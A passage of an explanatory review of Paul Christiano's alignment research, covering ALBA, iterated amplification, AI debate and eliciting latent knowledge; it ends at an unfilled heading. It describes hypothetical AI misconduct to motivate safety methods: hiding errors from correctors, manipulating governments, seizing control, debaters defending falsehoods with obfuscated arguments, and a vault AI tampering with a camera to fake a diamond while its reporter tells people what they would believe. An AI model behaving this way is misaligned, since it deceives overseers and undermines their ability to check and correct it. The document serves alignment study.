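# Paul Christiano's alignment research, from iterated amplification to eliciting latent knowledge and heuristic arguments

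## 2014–2016: learning from human approval, and the ALBA proposal

Paul Christiano is an American researcher who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. Since the mid-2010s he has looked for a way to train powerful, reliable AI that performs as well as AI trained without regard for reliability. His early proposals tried to extend human judgment step by step with the help of AI assistants. He later worked on getting a model to report the information it holds, and then on computing a neural network's behaviour from its weights. As of late 2026 he again heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

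### The oversight problem and the terms around it

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to take well-rewarded actions more often. In a game, the rules supply the reward, but most useful work has no such rules, so people must supply it, for instance by rating what the system does. That works only while people can tell good work from bad. Christiano gave the example of urban planning. People could train a system to produce city plans that sound good to them, and it might plan about as well as they do. To train a better planner, they would need to know which plans really are better, and they have no obvious way to learn this without spending billions of dollars trying the plans out.

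Christiano calls the property he wants intent alignment. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined an aligned system as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". The definition covers motive but not competence. An assistant who wrongly believes you like apples and buys you some is aligned in this sense, even if you prefer oranges. The independent researcher Wei Dai objected that such a narrow term obscures urgent problems, such as an AI that corrupts its users' values while trying to help them. Christiano agreed that a definition should not settle which problem matters most, but kept the term so he could discuss motive separately.

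In November 2016 he argued that researchers should concentrate on "prosaic AI alignment", which means aligning powerful AI built with roughly the learning methods of the day and no new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of human-level AI arriving this way at more than 10 percent. To show the danger, he imagined a reinforcement learner running an automated company for profit. The company might sell cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate governments or extort its rivals. Owners and courts could contain it while it was weak, but nobody knew how to train it to serve its owners' interests once it was stronger than they were.

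Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, thought that nobody could align prosaic AI and that safety would require a much deeper theory of intelligence. Christiano answered that a claim of impossibility has to rule out every solution anyone might devise, and that no existing argument came close. If the pessimists were right, he added, the world needed to know soon, because it would then have to rely on coordination between AI developers. (He reread this post in 2026, by which time his own method had changed a great deal.)

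The last basic term is the *alignment tax*, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry of that name defines as the additional cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. As Christiano remarked, anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much one gives up. According to the entry of the same name on the forum LessWrong, the tax can range from no loss of performance, in which case nobody has a reason to skip alignment, to a total loss, which makes alignment useless in practice. Society can persuade developers to accept the tax or find methods that lower it. Christiano's technical work aims to lower it, and he calls a method competitive if the tax is small.

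He had two reasons for insisting on this. The first was developers' incentives. Christiano's (2017) slides, *Scalable AI control*, compare a "benchmark" AI with an "aligned analog" that should be nearly as efficient and stay so as the underlying techniques improve. If the analog falls behind, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI gains influence. That leaves a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on the size of the gap. The second reason was intellectual honesty. Researchers can usually tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but they can only guess how far an uncompetitive one would lag, and they tend to guess optimistically. Christiano therefore asked that the share of resources spent on alignment shrink toward zero as systems grow more powerful.

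Dai thought this too hopeful, because an aligned system needs extra machinery that somebody must design, maintain and secure. Christiano found an example that might make his most ambitious goal impossible. In it, an algorithm models how people judge translations and then searches for the translation with the best predicted score. He could not see how to build an aligned system that used the same method equally well.

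### Acting on approval

Most people writing about AI safety in 2014 assumed that advanced systems would pursue goals, and asked how to give them good ones. That December, Christiano described an alternative in *Approval directed agents*, using the example of an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh does not have to rate every action, because Arthur learns to predict his ratings from the ones he does give.

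Under this design, Arthur can perform only as well as the weaker of Arthur and Hugh. A chess program that aims to win can play a move whose point Hugh would never see, but Arthur plays a move only if it looks good to both of them. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less harm under this design. An AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from people who would correct it. By contrast, if Hugh rates actions lazily, Arthur merely acts lazily, and Hugh will probably notice. Arthur can also change its own design, or even its overseer, whenever Hugh would approve, so an early design choice need not be permanent.

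The scheme depends heavily on how Hugh gives his ratings. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99. Arthur drives despite the 1 percent risk of death, because a fatal collapse is rated no worse than a needless detour. To prevent this, Hugh has to penalise a collapse far more than a needless detour, or judge the choice by what Arthur could have known when making it.

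Critics saw a deeper problem, which was that if Arthur searches through enough possible actions, it may find one whose description persuades Hugh to approve it. The natural remedy is an overseer smarter than the process that generates the proposals. Three weeks after the first essay, Christiano proposed creating such an overseer by letting Hugh consult Arthur while evaluating Arthur's actions. A weak agent with plenty of time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then help oversee an even smarter one.

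In January 2016 he named the limit of this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he too had the machine. Hugh can ask a copy of himself, which can ask further copies, without end. Christiano considered HCH the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. No one can build HCH, so he also defined versions that someone could. In one, an algorithm predicts what Hugh would say after consulting that same algorithm. In another, a reinforcement learner seeks the approval of a Hugh who can consult that same learner. Neither can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano was unsure whether either would be as capable, but he guessed that the reinforcement learning version probably would be and the prediction version probably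 would not.

### How ALBA works

ALBA, which Christiano published in February 2016, turned these ideas into an explicit training procedure. It takes an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as given. The code on Christiano's slides simply imports one from a module called "capabilities" and then defines a function named "hopefully_aligned_agent", whose input is a human expert. ALBA's own job is to produce the reward, and it does so in a loop:

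1. The expert trains a weak, fast agent by rating its actions.
2. The expert and copies of that agent work together, with more time and memory, and reach better decisions than either could alone. This slow team becomes the new overseer.
3. The team's ratings train a new fast agent, which takes the old agent's place in step 2.

Christiano later called the second step amplification, and he called training a fast agent from a slow overseer distillation. Each agent tries to maximise only the rating of its next action, so it has no incentive to sacrifice approval now for more approval later. Any foresight it shows has to come from the overseer's judgment of long-term consequences. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote about the scheme in a post titled *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* A reader who summarised the scheme in the discussion of that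 post concluded that the first agent is faster than the human but no more effective at anything.

The extra ability comes from dividing a question among copies of the agent. Suppose Hugh spends ten minutes on any question, and the first agent learns to give, in one second, the answers he would give after ten minutes. A city asks which of two bridge designs will cost less over fifty years, which is too much for Hugh to work out in ten minutes. He splits it into six smaller questions about construction, repainting, closures and so on, gives them to six copies of the agent, and spends his ten minutes combining their replies. The answer draws on the equivalent of 70 minutes of his thought. Ratings from Hugh and the six copies then train a second agent to answer questions of this size in one second.

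In the next round, the city asks whether it should dig a tunnel or run ferries instead of building a bridge. Hugh again asks six sub-questions, but each can now be as large as the original comparison of two bridges. The answer represents 10 + 6 × 70 = 430 minutes of thought, although Hugh has still worked for only ten. If *T* is the number of minutes of thought behind one answer, each round turns *T* into 10 + 6*T*. After five rounds, an answer represents about 1,550 hours of thought. In effect, each round adds a level to the tree of Hughs in HCH, and distillation means nobody has to run the whole tree.

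The numbers are based on the assumptions that every large question splits into parts that a person can handle in ten minutes, and that each agent copies its overseer without loss. The team's slowness is less of a problem because it has to rate only a fraction of the agent's decisions. It can therefore spend a day on a decision that the agent made in a second.

### What each round has to preserve

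The case for ALBA has the form of a proof by induction. Hugh's intentions are good by assumption. If the overseer in one round is trying to do what Hugh wants, and neither distillation nor amplification spoils this, then the overseer in the next round will be too.

Distillation requires the overseer to understand the work it is rating. An agent asked to write a story might copy one from an obscure book, and an overseer who does not know the book would give it a high rating. Christiano used the term informed oversight for the problem of giving the overseer enough insight into the agent's work. The agent must also behave well in situations that did not occur in training, since an agent that earns good ratings on every test may still do something disastrous on a rare input. He hoped to find such inputs with red teams, which are people or systems that deliberately search for them. Finally, the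 agent has to learn from few ratings, because careful ratings take a lot of effort.

Christiano wrote that, for amplification to work, the human, the agent and the extra time together must outperform the agent alone "while remaining aligned". Amplification might not meet either requirement, because some tasks may not break into parts, and a team whose members each mean well may still reach a decision that none of them would endorse. In 2016, the idea that it could meet both was an untested conjecture. OpenAI ran the first tests of amplification in 2018.

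### Early criticism

In the post that prompted the summary above, Armstrong doubted that "aligned" keeps its meaning as an agent's capacity grows. Suppose a reward function *r* matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances. The human passes a reward on to the first agent, the amplified agent passes one on to the second, and in the best case these rewards settle on *r*. Eventually some agent becomes powerful enough to take over. It does so with the full agreement of the agent before it, since they share an objective, and then pushes the world into extraordinary circumstances where maximising *r* is a disaster. The disaster results from the agent's increased power to change its circumstances, not from any drift in goals.

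Christiano replied that the argument fails if "aligned" means trying to do what people want. An agent that chooses *r* for its successor, when people can plainly see that *r* would cost them control, is no longer trying to do what they want. Armstrong answered that finding out what humans really want seemed to be the core of the problem. Christiano disagreed. He said he did not know what Armstrong really wanted even in everyday matters, but could still try his best to help him get it, and could do the same for an alien. He conceded that a trained system may generalise catastrophically to new situations, and Armstrong said that this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano considered this a separate problem, because a system trained on a perfect reward could fail in the same way. That seems right, but the problem still matters for ALBA, which trains a new agent in every round and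 needs each one to generalise well. Another reader pointed out that people may not notice a conflict between *r* and their interests until the consequences arrive, whereas Christiano's reply had relied on their seeing it.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, assessed the agenda more broadly in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017). She admired it because it "goes for the throat" and yields an actual strategy, which she summarised as working out how a badly motivated actor would gain power and then building an equally powerful system with better aims. But she argued that ALBA could only copy abilities that come from learning with feedback, so it could not match an AI built on a theory of reasoning or one that evolved in a single large simulated world. She also found the argument for ALBA hard to act on. She thought it plausible that amplification, informed oversight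 and red teams would each work, but there was no formal model of human reasoning that could show this.

Christiano agreed that AI has sources of power other than learning, but he considered learning the most urgent to address because he thought it was already the dominant component of powerful AI and the hardest to make safe. Later events have supported his view of its dominance, since the leading systems of 2026 are products of large-scale learning. He also expected to analyse amplification without a full theory of human reasoning, by relying on plausible empirical assumptions and very good evidence for them.

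Dai asked why learning itself had to be aligned, when engineers might instead make it well understood and well behaved and use it as one part of a larger aligned design that also contained search and logic. Christiano answered that the learned part would have to be benign in either case. He also said that learning alone might be enough to build a whole AI, and he thought this was the single most likely route, though not a likely one in absolute terms. He believed search would fit into ALBA without much trouble.

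In the discussion under Taylor's post, Dai also objected that ALBA replaces human deliberation with an opaque trained imitation of it. He could not see what evidence would ever justify trusting the imitation on philosophical questions, where nobody can check the answer. Christiano aimed only for an AI that is competent and leaves people in control while they do their own reflecting. He compared it to a toaster, which people can sensibly use without a philosophical account of the engineer who designed it. Dai replied that it is easy to show that a toaster has no influence on one's reasoning, but much harder to show this of a complex object that nobody designed to be easy to reason about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote a longer critique of ALBA and its successor, which MIRI (2018) published. Christiano had told Taylor that he expected "many more pivots and adjustments" before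 either the approach worked or he learned why it could not.

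## 2017–2020: iterated amplification and debate at OpenAI

Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and joined OpenAI to research alignment. According to AXRP, he eventually ran its language model alignment team. ALBA had assumed that a machine could learn from a person's approval with a practical amount of feedback. But deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions, needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could rate. His first major result at OpenAI addressed this problem.

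### Learning from human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained two networks side by side. One chose actions in a game or a simulated robot. The other predicted what a person would think of those actions, and its predictions served as the reward. To train it, a person watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards the network assigns to two clips, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

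exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

Equal totals give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the agent did. On simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons produced nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, although nobody had written a reward for that task. Results on Atari games were more mixed. The agent did better than ordinary reinforcement learning at a driving game, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People also had to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changed. When the researchers instead collected all the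 comparisons at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

This was a working version of the 2014 idea of an agent that predicts its overseer's ratings. It still required a person who could recognise good behaviour, so it worked for a backflip, which anyone can recognise, but did not solve the urban planner's problem.

### Iterated amplification

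Christiano's answer to that problem was iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. Like ALBA, it alternated between amplification and distillation. ALBA had specified reinforcement learning on the slow team's approval, but IDA left the training method open, so the fast agent could also imitate the team. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the imitative version, in which Amp(*M*) is a human answering a question with access to a model *M*. Training repeatedly pushes *M* to imitate Amp(*M*).

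Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested this version. They replaced ALBA's separate rounds with continuous training of a single agent, X. Four processes ran at once:

1. An overseer answered a question by putting sub-questions to X, and the program recorded every step.
2. A second model learned from these records to imitate the overseer.
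3. The imitator, also with X's help, answered many more questions.
4. X learned to give the resulting answers directly.

One of the five tasks shows how ability builds up. X received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where a given item would be after up to 63 shuffles. To find its position after ten shuffles, the overseer asked X for its position after five, then asked where an item starting from there would be after five more. At first X answered at random, but the overseer could look up the effect of a single shuffle, so it could work out two or three without X's help. Once X had learned those answers, the overseer could use them to work out four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and tracing a variable through 64 assignments.

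For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on the correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned almost as quickly, with about twice the computation per question, and consulted the overseer only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. It needed so few consultations because learning to split one of these questions is much easier than learning to answer it.

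The overseer, however, was a short hand-written program. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can break real tasks into parts. They had also chosen the training questions so that every sub-question was of a kind X had practised, and a designer would have to arrange this again for messier work. Because they measured only accuracy, the results concern just one of ALBA's two requirements, that the team outperform the agent, and not the other, that the team stay aligned.

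The trained agent does not have to follow the overseer's decomposition. It may find a faster method that treats the problem as a whole, which helps make IDA competitive. As a result, someone who understands every step of the decomposition may still not know how the agent reaches its answers.

For real tasks, the researchers relied on an analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals. They argued that a team of copies has an easier job because it needs to be only slightly better than a single copy to provide a useful training signal, its members can work one after another, and they have no conflicting interests.

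### Yudkowsky's critique

Yudkowsky had already challenged the idea of dividing thought in this way, in the critique that MIRI (2018) published that May. He imagined agents that each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra, and asked how a succession of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that depends on calculus and has no everyday metaphor. He thought they could do it only by following instructions they did not understand, like people operating a computer by hand. Their good intentions would then not influence the result, he argued, because none of them could tell whether it was good or harmful.

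Christiano agreed that a system made of aligned agents is not necessarily aligned. He argued that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He hoped to start with weak agents that were not "internally doing problematic optimization", and to combine them without introducing any. If the team did introduce some, he conceded, "we're back to square one". He thought the disagreement was about whether intellectual work can be divided, and wanted to settle it by experiment. The tests published that October could not settle it, because their hand-written overseer already contained the whole method. The copies of X therefore resembled Yudkowsky's rule-followers more than people thinking a problem through.

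Yudkowsky's other main objection was to the use of imitation, though he found it the most interesting part of the scheme because a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be equally trustworthy. Ordinary training offers no such guarantee, since a developer can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube but can much less easily check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. However, he argued, an AI able to imitate a person perfectly would have to be extremely powerful, and developers would need some other way of making that AI safe. An imperfect imitation might be wrong in ways that people cannot detect. IDA would then assemble such imitations into teams and imitate the teams, and Yudkowsky did not see why the original person's goodness would survive.

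Christiano replied that he did not expect perfect imitation. The copies could "mess up all over the place", provided that their mistakes made them less capable rather than harmful. To ensure this, he needed informed oversight and a way of preventing disastrous behaviour on rare inputs. If either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". His answer to the charge that small errors must destroy alignment therefore depended on solving two open problems. In the October experiments, errors accumulated slightly from one level to the next, because the team needed several correct sub-answers to produce one correct answer. He was willing to tolerate such failures of competence.

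They also discussed computational overhead. Yudkowsky remembered a scheme that trained a million predictors and checked them against one another. Christiano said he had offered it as one possibility and had since become pessimistic about it, and that even a tenfold slowdown would be almost fatal to the project. Yudkowsky concluded that the approach would not work in its present state, but still urged donors to give Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real, and thought that MIRI's more theoretical research would eventually run into them too.

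He was still fairly hopeful a year later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he guessed that failure to align AI would reduce the future's expected value by about 10 percent, though he called the number made up. He gave researchers at least a one-in-three chance of completely solving the problem on paper in advance, an outcome he thought MIRI considered very unlikely. Even if they failed, he thought the problem might turn out to be easy, developers might fix it by trial and error, or people might decline to build dangerous systems. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, also listed a difference over what counts as success. Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans had been in, without having to guarantee the alignment of every later generation.

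Much of this optimism came from his experience with algorithmic problems, which he thought usually turn out to be either impossible or solvable with moderate effort. His optimism did not depend on the details of IDA, and he told AI Impacts he doubted any eventual solution would look like the pseudocode he might write for it at the time.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with an alternative to amplification while trying to understand it better. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge. Each system answers a question, and the two take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and one side's win is the other's loss. Both may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. After training, users can take the answer without holding the debate.

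The proposal is based on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of the first three statements might have chosen wrongly. Still, the judge does not have to consider every relevant fact about the two places. Each debater picks the objection most likely to win, so a single line of argument gives evidence about all the others.

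Debate can help a judge check a claim that would take too long to verify directly. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to count each half separately. There are 15 up to 50 and 10 above it, so to reach 26 she must give a false count for at least one half. Bob picks that half and Alice has to split it again, while the judge only checks that her counts add up. After about seven splits they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test for primality. For the primes up to a trillion, it would take about 40 splits.

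Irving and colleagues framed this in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only check proposed answers can handle problems in NP, those whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long that takes. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows a fixed procedure. Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy for human debate and left the question of whether people could judge well enough to experiments.

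The paper's one formal experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters, who could see the whole image, each claimed a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 percent of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent.

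The liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. When the researchers dropped this rule, the honest debater's success fell to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. The comparison with random pixels is also somewhat uneven, because the judge chose among ten digits when shown random pixels but between only two claims in the debate, though the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies to win an image. The experiment supports the idea that a well-informed opponent can expose a lie to a poorly informed judge. It does not show that debaters learn to be honest, since the researchers assigned one to tell the truth and chose both players' moves with a search algorithm. The players also could not lie about a pixel, whereas people debating in words can lie about almost anything.

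Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might cling to false beliefs whatever the debaters said. They also noted that many judgments combine several weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows only one line of argument. But debate had an advantage over amplification, which relies on a person or an imitation of one to think of the right sub-questions. In debate, a capable opponent looks for the weak points, so the method might work even where no person would know what to ask.

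### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Barnes and Christiano found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater might make an ambiguous claim and later choose whichever meaning suited the argument. For AI debaters, the remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made the claim. The opponent could then question the copy, which would not know what part of the argument was in dispute.

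OpenAI's debate researchers had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. To defend a wrong answer, a debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater uses this claim as support and defends it in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument contains a few false steps among many true ones, and neither side knows which are false. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, but can say only that each step has a 0.1 percent chance of being the wrong one.

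A judge cannot simply reject long arguments of this kind, because honest ones can look the same. A dishonest opponent can claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 steps. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure about an individual step, and Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

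They gave a simplified example based on RSA-2048, a number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. A dishonest debater who says it has none picks a number *X*, then claims there is no factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if an honest debater could reliably tell which one, they could factor the number.

Christiano had hoped that debaters could establish that an enormous argument was sound by examining a small part of it. If they cannot find an argument's flaws, the judge can trust it only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes. If it is short, the debaters could simply write it all out and have a model check every step. Barnes and Christiano thought this might be an important limit on both debate and IDA, because many important decisions have neither a short justification nor a robust one. An expert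 may have good reason to be 90 percent sure of something without being able to spell out an argument that a layperson could check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras reduced the difficulty in a later theoretical paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They designed debates in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a computation that is short for an AI may still be far too long to write out in steps that people can judge. Debaters then have to break it into sub-problems and explore only a few, which brings back the obfuscation problem.

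The same three researchers proposed a repair in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to assign each part a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the RSA example, the estimator can give both claims probabilities that reflect its ignorance but still make the conclusion unlikely. The dishonest prover would need to know something about where the factors are to object successfully, and the honest side no longer has to find the hidden flaw.

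An honest prover needs an additional assumption called stability, roughly that the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in the probabilities of its parts. Without it, the debate may fail to establish something true, but an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument. This makes the method safer than the original, though perhaps less useful on complicated questions. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator of modest size exists; training would still have to find it.

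Since Christiano turned to other work, the main contributors to this theory have included Brown-Cohen at Google DeepMind and Irving, who moved to the UK AI Security Institute. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concerns the demands on the human judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the concern that debaters can follow the rules honestly and still disclose information they should not.

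### What a model knows but does not report

In 2020, Christiano described a limit that would remain even if debaters could find every flaw. A model trained to predict what Alice will say may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but people can check only its predictions of her words. He called a fact accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on checkable facts would also report it correctly without further training. Alice's thoughts may be inaccessible. If a user can check only what appears on a computer's screen, whether someone has secretly compromised the computer may be inaccessible too.

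Training the model to give plausible and consistent answers about Alice's thoughts does not solve the problem. The model could do equally well in training by learning to report what it has worked out or by learning to give whatever answer its trainers would rate most highly. The second might even be easier to learn, because the model would only have to apply its existing understanding of people to its trainers, without learning to put what it has worked out about Alice into words.

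Amplification and debate may not help when knowledge has no chain of reasons behind it. An experienced programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain, from intuitions that have worked well in the past. A model could acquire similar intuitions from millions of examples. No team of people answering small questions would reproduce them, so an agent that learns from the team would never acquire them. Christiano therefore thought it implausible that either method could be a complete solution by itself.

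This mattered to him because of competitiveness. People who could use only accessible facts would be at a disadvantage against AI systems that used everything they knew. He compared their position to that of a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. Its code, research and customers' goodwill would all deteriorate because the measurements don't capture them. When a reader asked whether he had become more pessimistic about amplification, he said he had not, and that he was trying to identify its hardest cases, which he expected other approaches to alignment to struggle with too.

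One response, which he called learning the prior, was to let people's background beliefs guide how a model generalises. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* illustrates it with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs, every husky stands on snow, but in the new ones some stand on grass. A neural network might learn to identify huskies by the snow. People who cannot name the breed still know that the ground under a dog does not determine it. The method therefore searches for a set of written notes, *z*, that maximises

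log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *z*).

The first term measures how plausible people find the notes. The second measures how well people who use them predict the known label *yᵢ* of each photograph *xᵢ*. Notes about a husky's ears and coat could score well on both. People use the best notes to label a sample of the new photographs, and a network learns to imitate their labels. The network can then label the rest without having to generalize from photographs taken on snow to ones taken on grass.

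For a harder subject, the notes might be too long for anyone to read, so people would need amplification or debate to use them. The notes would also have to put the model's knowledge into terms that people understand, which is difficult for the kind of intuition that had caused the trouble. Christiano said in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in spring 2021, that he left OpenAI largely to spend more time on conceptual and theoretical problems.

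## 2021–2022: the Alignment Research Center and eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and introduced ARC that April in *Announcing the alignment research center*. He was its only researcher at first, but hoped to build a small team to work on theory and later to help AI companies adopt the results. "Now I just stare at whiteboards," he told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, having spent years mostly writing code.

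Christiano said he had put theory aside in 2016 to help get practical work started, and was now picking it up again. He denied that he had returned to it because he had decided the existing algorithms weren't ready. But he already had doubts about amplification. Until mid-2017 he had thought that something like it might work without many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed further fundamental ingredients.

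### Looking for a story of failure

Christiano described his way of working in *My research methodology* (2021). He called an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wanted a training method that would never produce such an AI, whatever neural networks turn out to learn. Working on paper, he would propose a method, then look for any plausible story in which it led to egregious misalignment or cost too much to be competitive. If he found even one, he would reject the method, revise it and start again.

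A story usually contained a few lines of code that a network might have learned, and a simple imaginary world in which that code did well in training. In a story about learning the prior, Christiano's search for notes that help people make predictions, he imagined an AI that predicts video by simulating every atom. Notes about atoms would let people predict the video too, but the search would not add which atoms make up a person, because that would make the notes longer without improving the predictions. He then noticed that the story was impossible, because a computer cannot simulate every atom of a world that contains it. But the same problem would arise if the AI's concepts were merely unfamiliar, so he kept the objection.

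He thought this demanding standard might make the work easier. Imagining one way for an algorithm to fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and a method that withstands every imagined failure should also work if AI develops in unexpected ways. He put the chance of finding such a method at 25 to 50 percent. If he failed, he expected to have found some simple cases in which misalignment seemed inevitable, and he thought those would be worth knowing about too.

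Many machine learning researchers distrusted theory that had so little contact with experiment. Christiano partly shared their concern. He thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to continue at the same time. Even a method that looked good on paper would need far more practical than theoretical work. But theorists could examine many methods in the time it takes to build one, and they could address problems that the models of 2021 were too weak to exhibit.

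Others objected that real networks do not learn anything as tidy as a simulation of physics. Christiano answered that he knew of no alignment method that depends on a network being messy, so a method that fails on simple reasoning would probably also fail on complicated reasoning. This is plausible, but his standard could still lead him to reject a method that would work on every network people actually build.

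Wei Dai asked Christiano why the example of cryptography did not make him much more pessimistic. Christiano replied that, in his experience, theorists can usually describe a possible attack on a system easily, and the problem is that nobody prioritizes it. At best, he hoped for convincing arguments backed by years of failed attempts to find a story that undermines them, and he did not expect a proof of safety.

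Critics at MIRI and at AI companies disagreed about how hard alignment was, but many in both groups expected Christiano to keep working on the theory without making progress. He told Filan that by the end of 2022 he would pretty much know if they were right, and could then wind the work down.

### The vault and the diamond

ARC's first major report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), was about the problem Christiano had raised in 2020, that a model may have information its trainers cannot check. The report illustrated this problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault.

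The vault has a camera and many anti-theft devices that are too complicated for its owner to operate. A network called the predictor receives footage from the camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches for the actions with the best predicted rating.

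Some of those actions might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, but the people watching see only a diamond. More cameras might help, but a capable enough system could fool those too, and Christiano and colleagues did not want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

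Instead, they wanted to ask the predictor whether the diamond was still there. They proposed adding a reporter, a component that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People would train the reporter on scenes they understood, such as ones in which a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious. The researchers hoped it would then answer honestly about scenes people did not understand.

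But, as Christiano had warned in 2020, this kind of training could produce either of two very different reporters. A direct translator reports what the predictor has worked out. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and reports that. Their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" differ only where people cannot supply the right label:

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
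|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails, and the camera shows the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond, and the camera shows a convincing fake | No | Yes | No |

Both reporters get a perfect score on the scenes that people label correctly, so training on that score does not favor the translator. Labeling mistakes favor the simulator. If people label 1,000 scenes and get ten wrong, a perfect translator matches 990 of the labels, while a perfect simulator matches all 1,000.

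Christiano and colleagues studied the difference by supposing that both the predictor and the person make inferences using Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for each point in space, recording what occupies it, while the person's has a single variable for the diamond's location. The translator finds the points that contain diamond and converts them into a value of the person's variable, such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The simulator takes only the footage and the actions and repeats the person's reasoning from them.

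"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" had no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something, so it kept to clear cases in which the question concerned a plain fact, the reporter's answer was unmistakably wrong, and the model relied on the truth to make its predictions. It did not require the reporter to settle what people value or to judge borderline cases.

### Why a better overseer may not be enough

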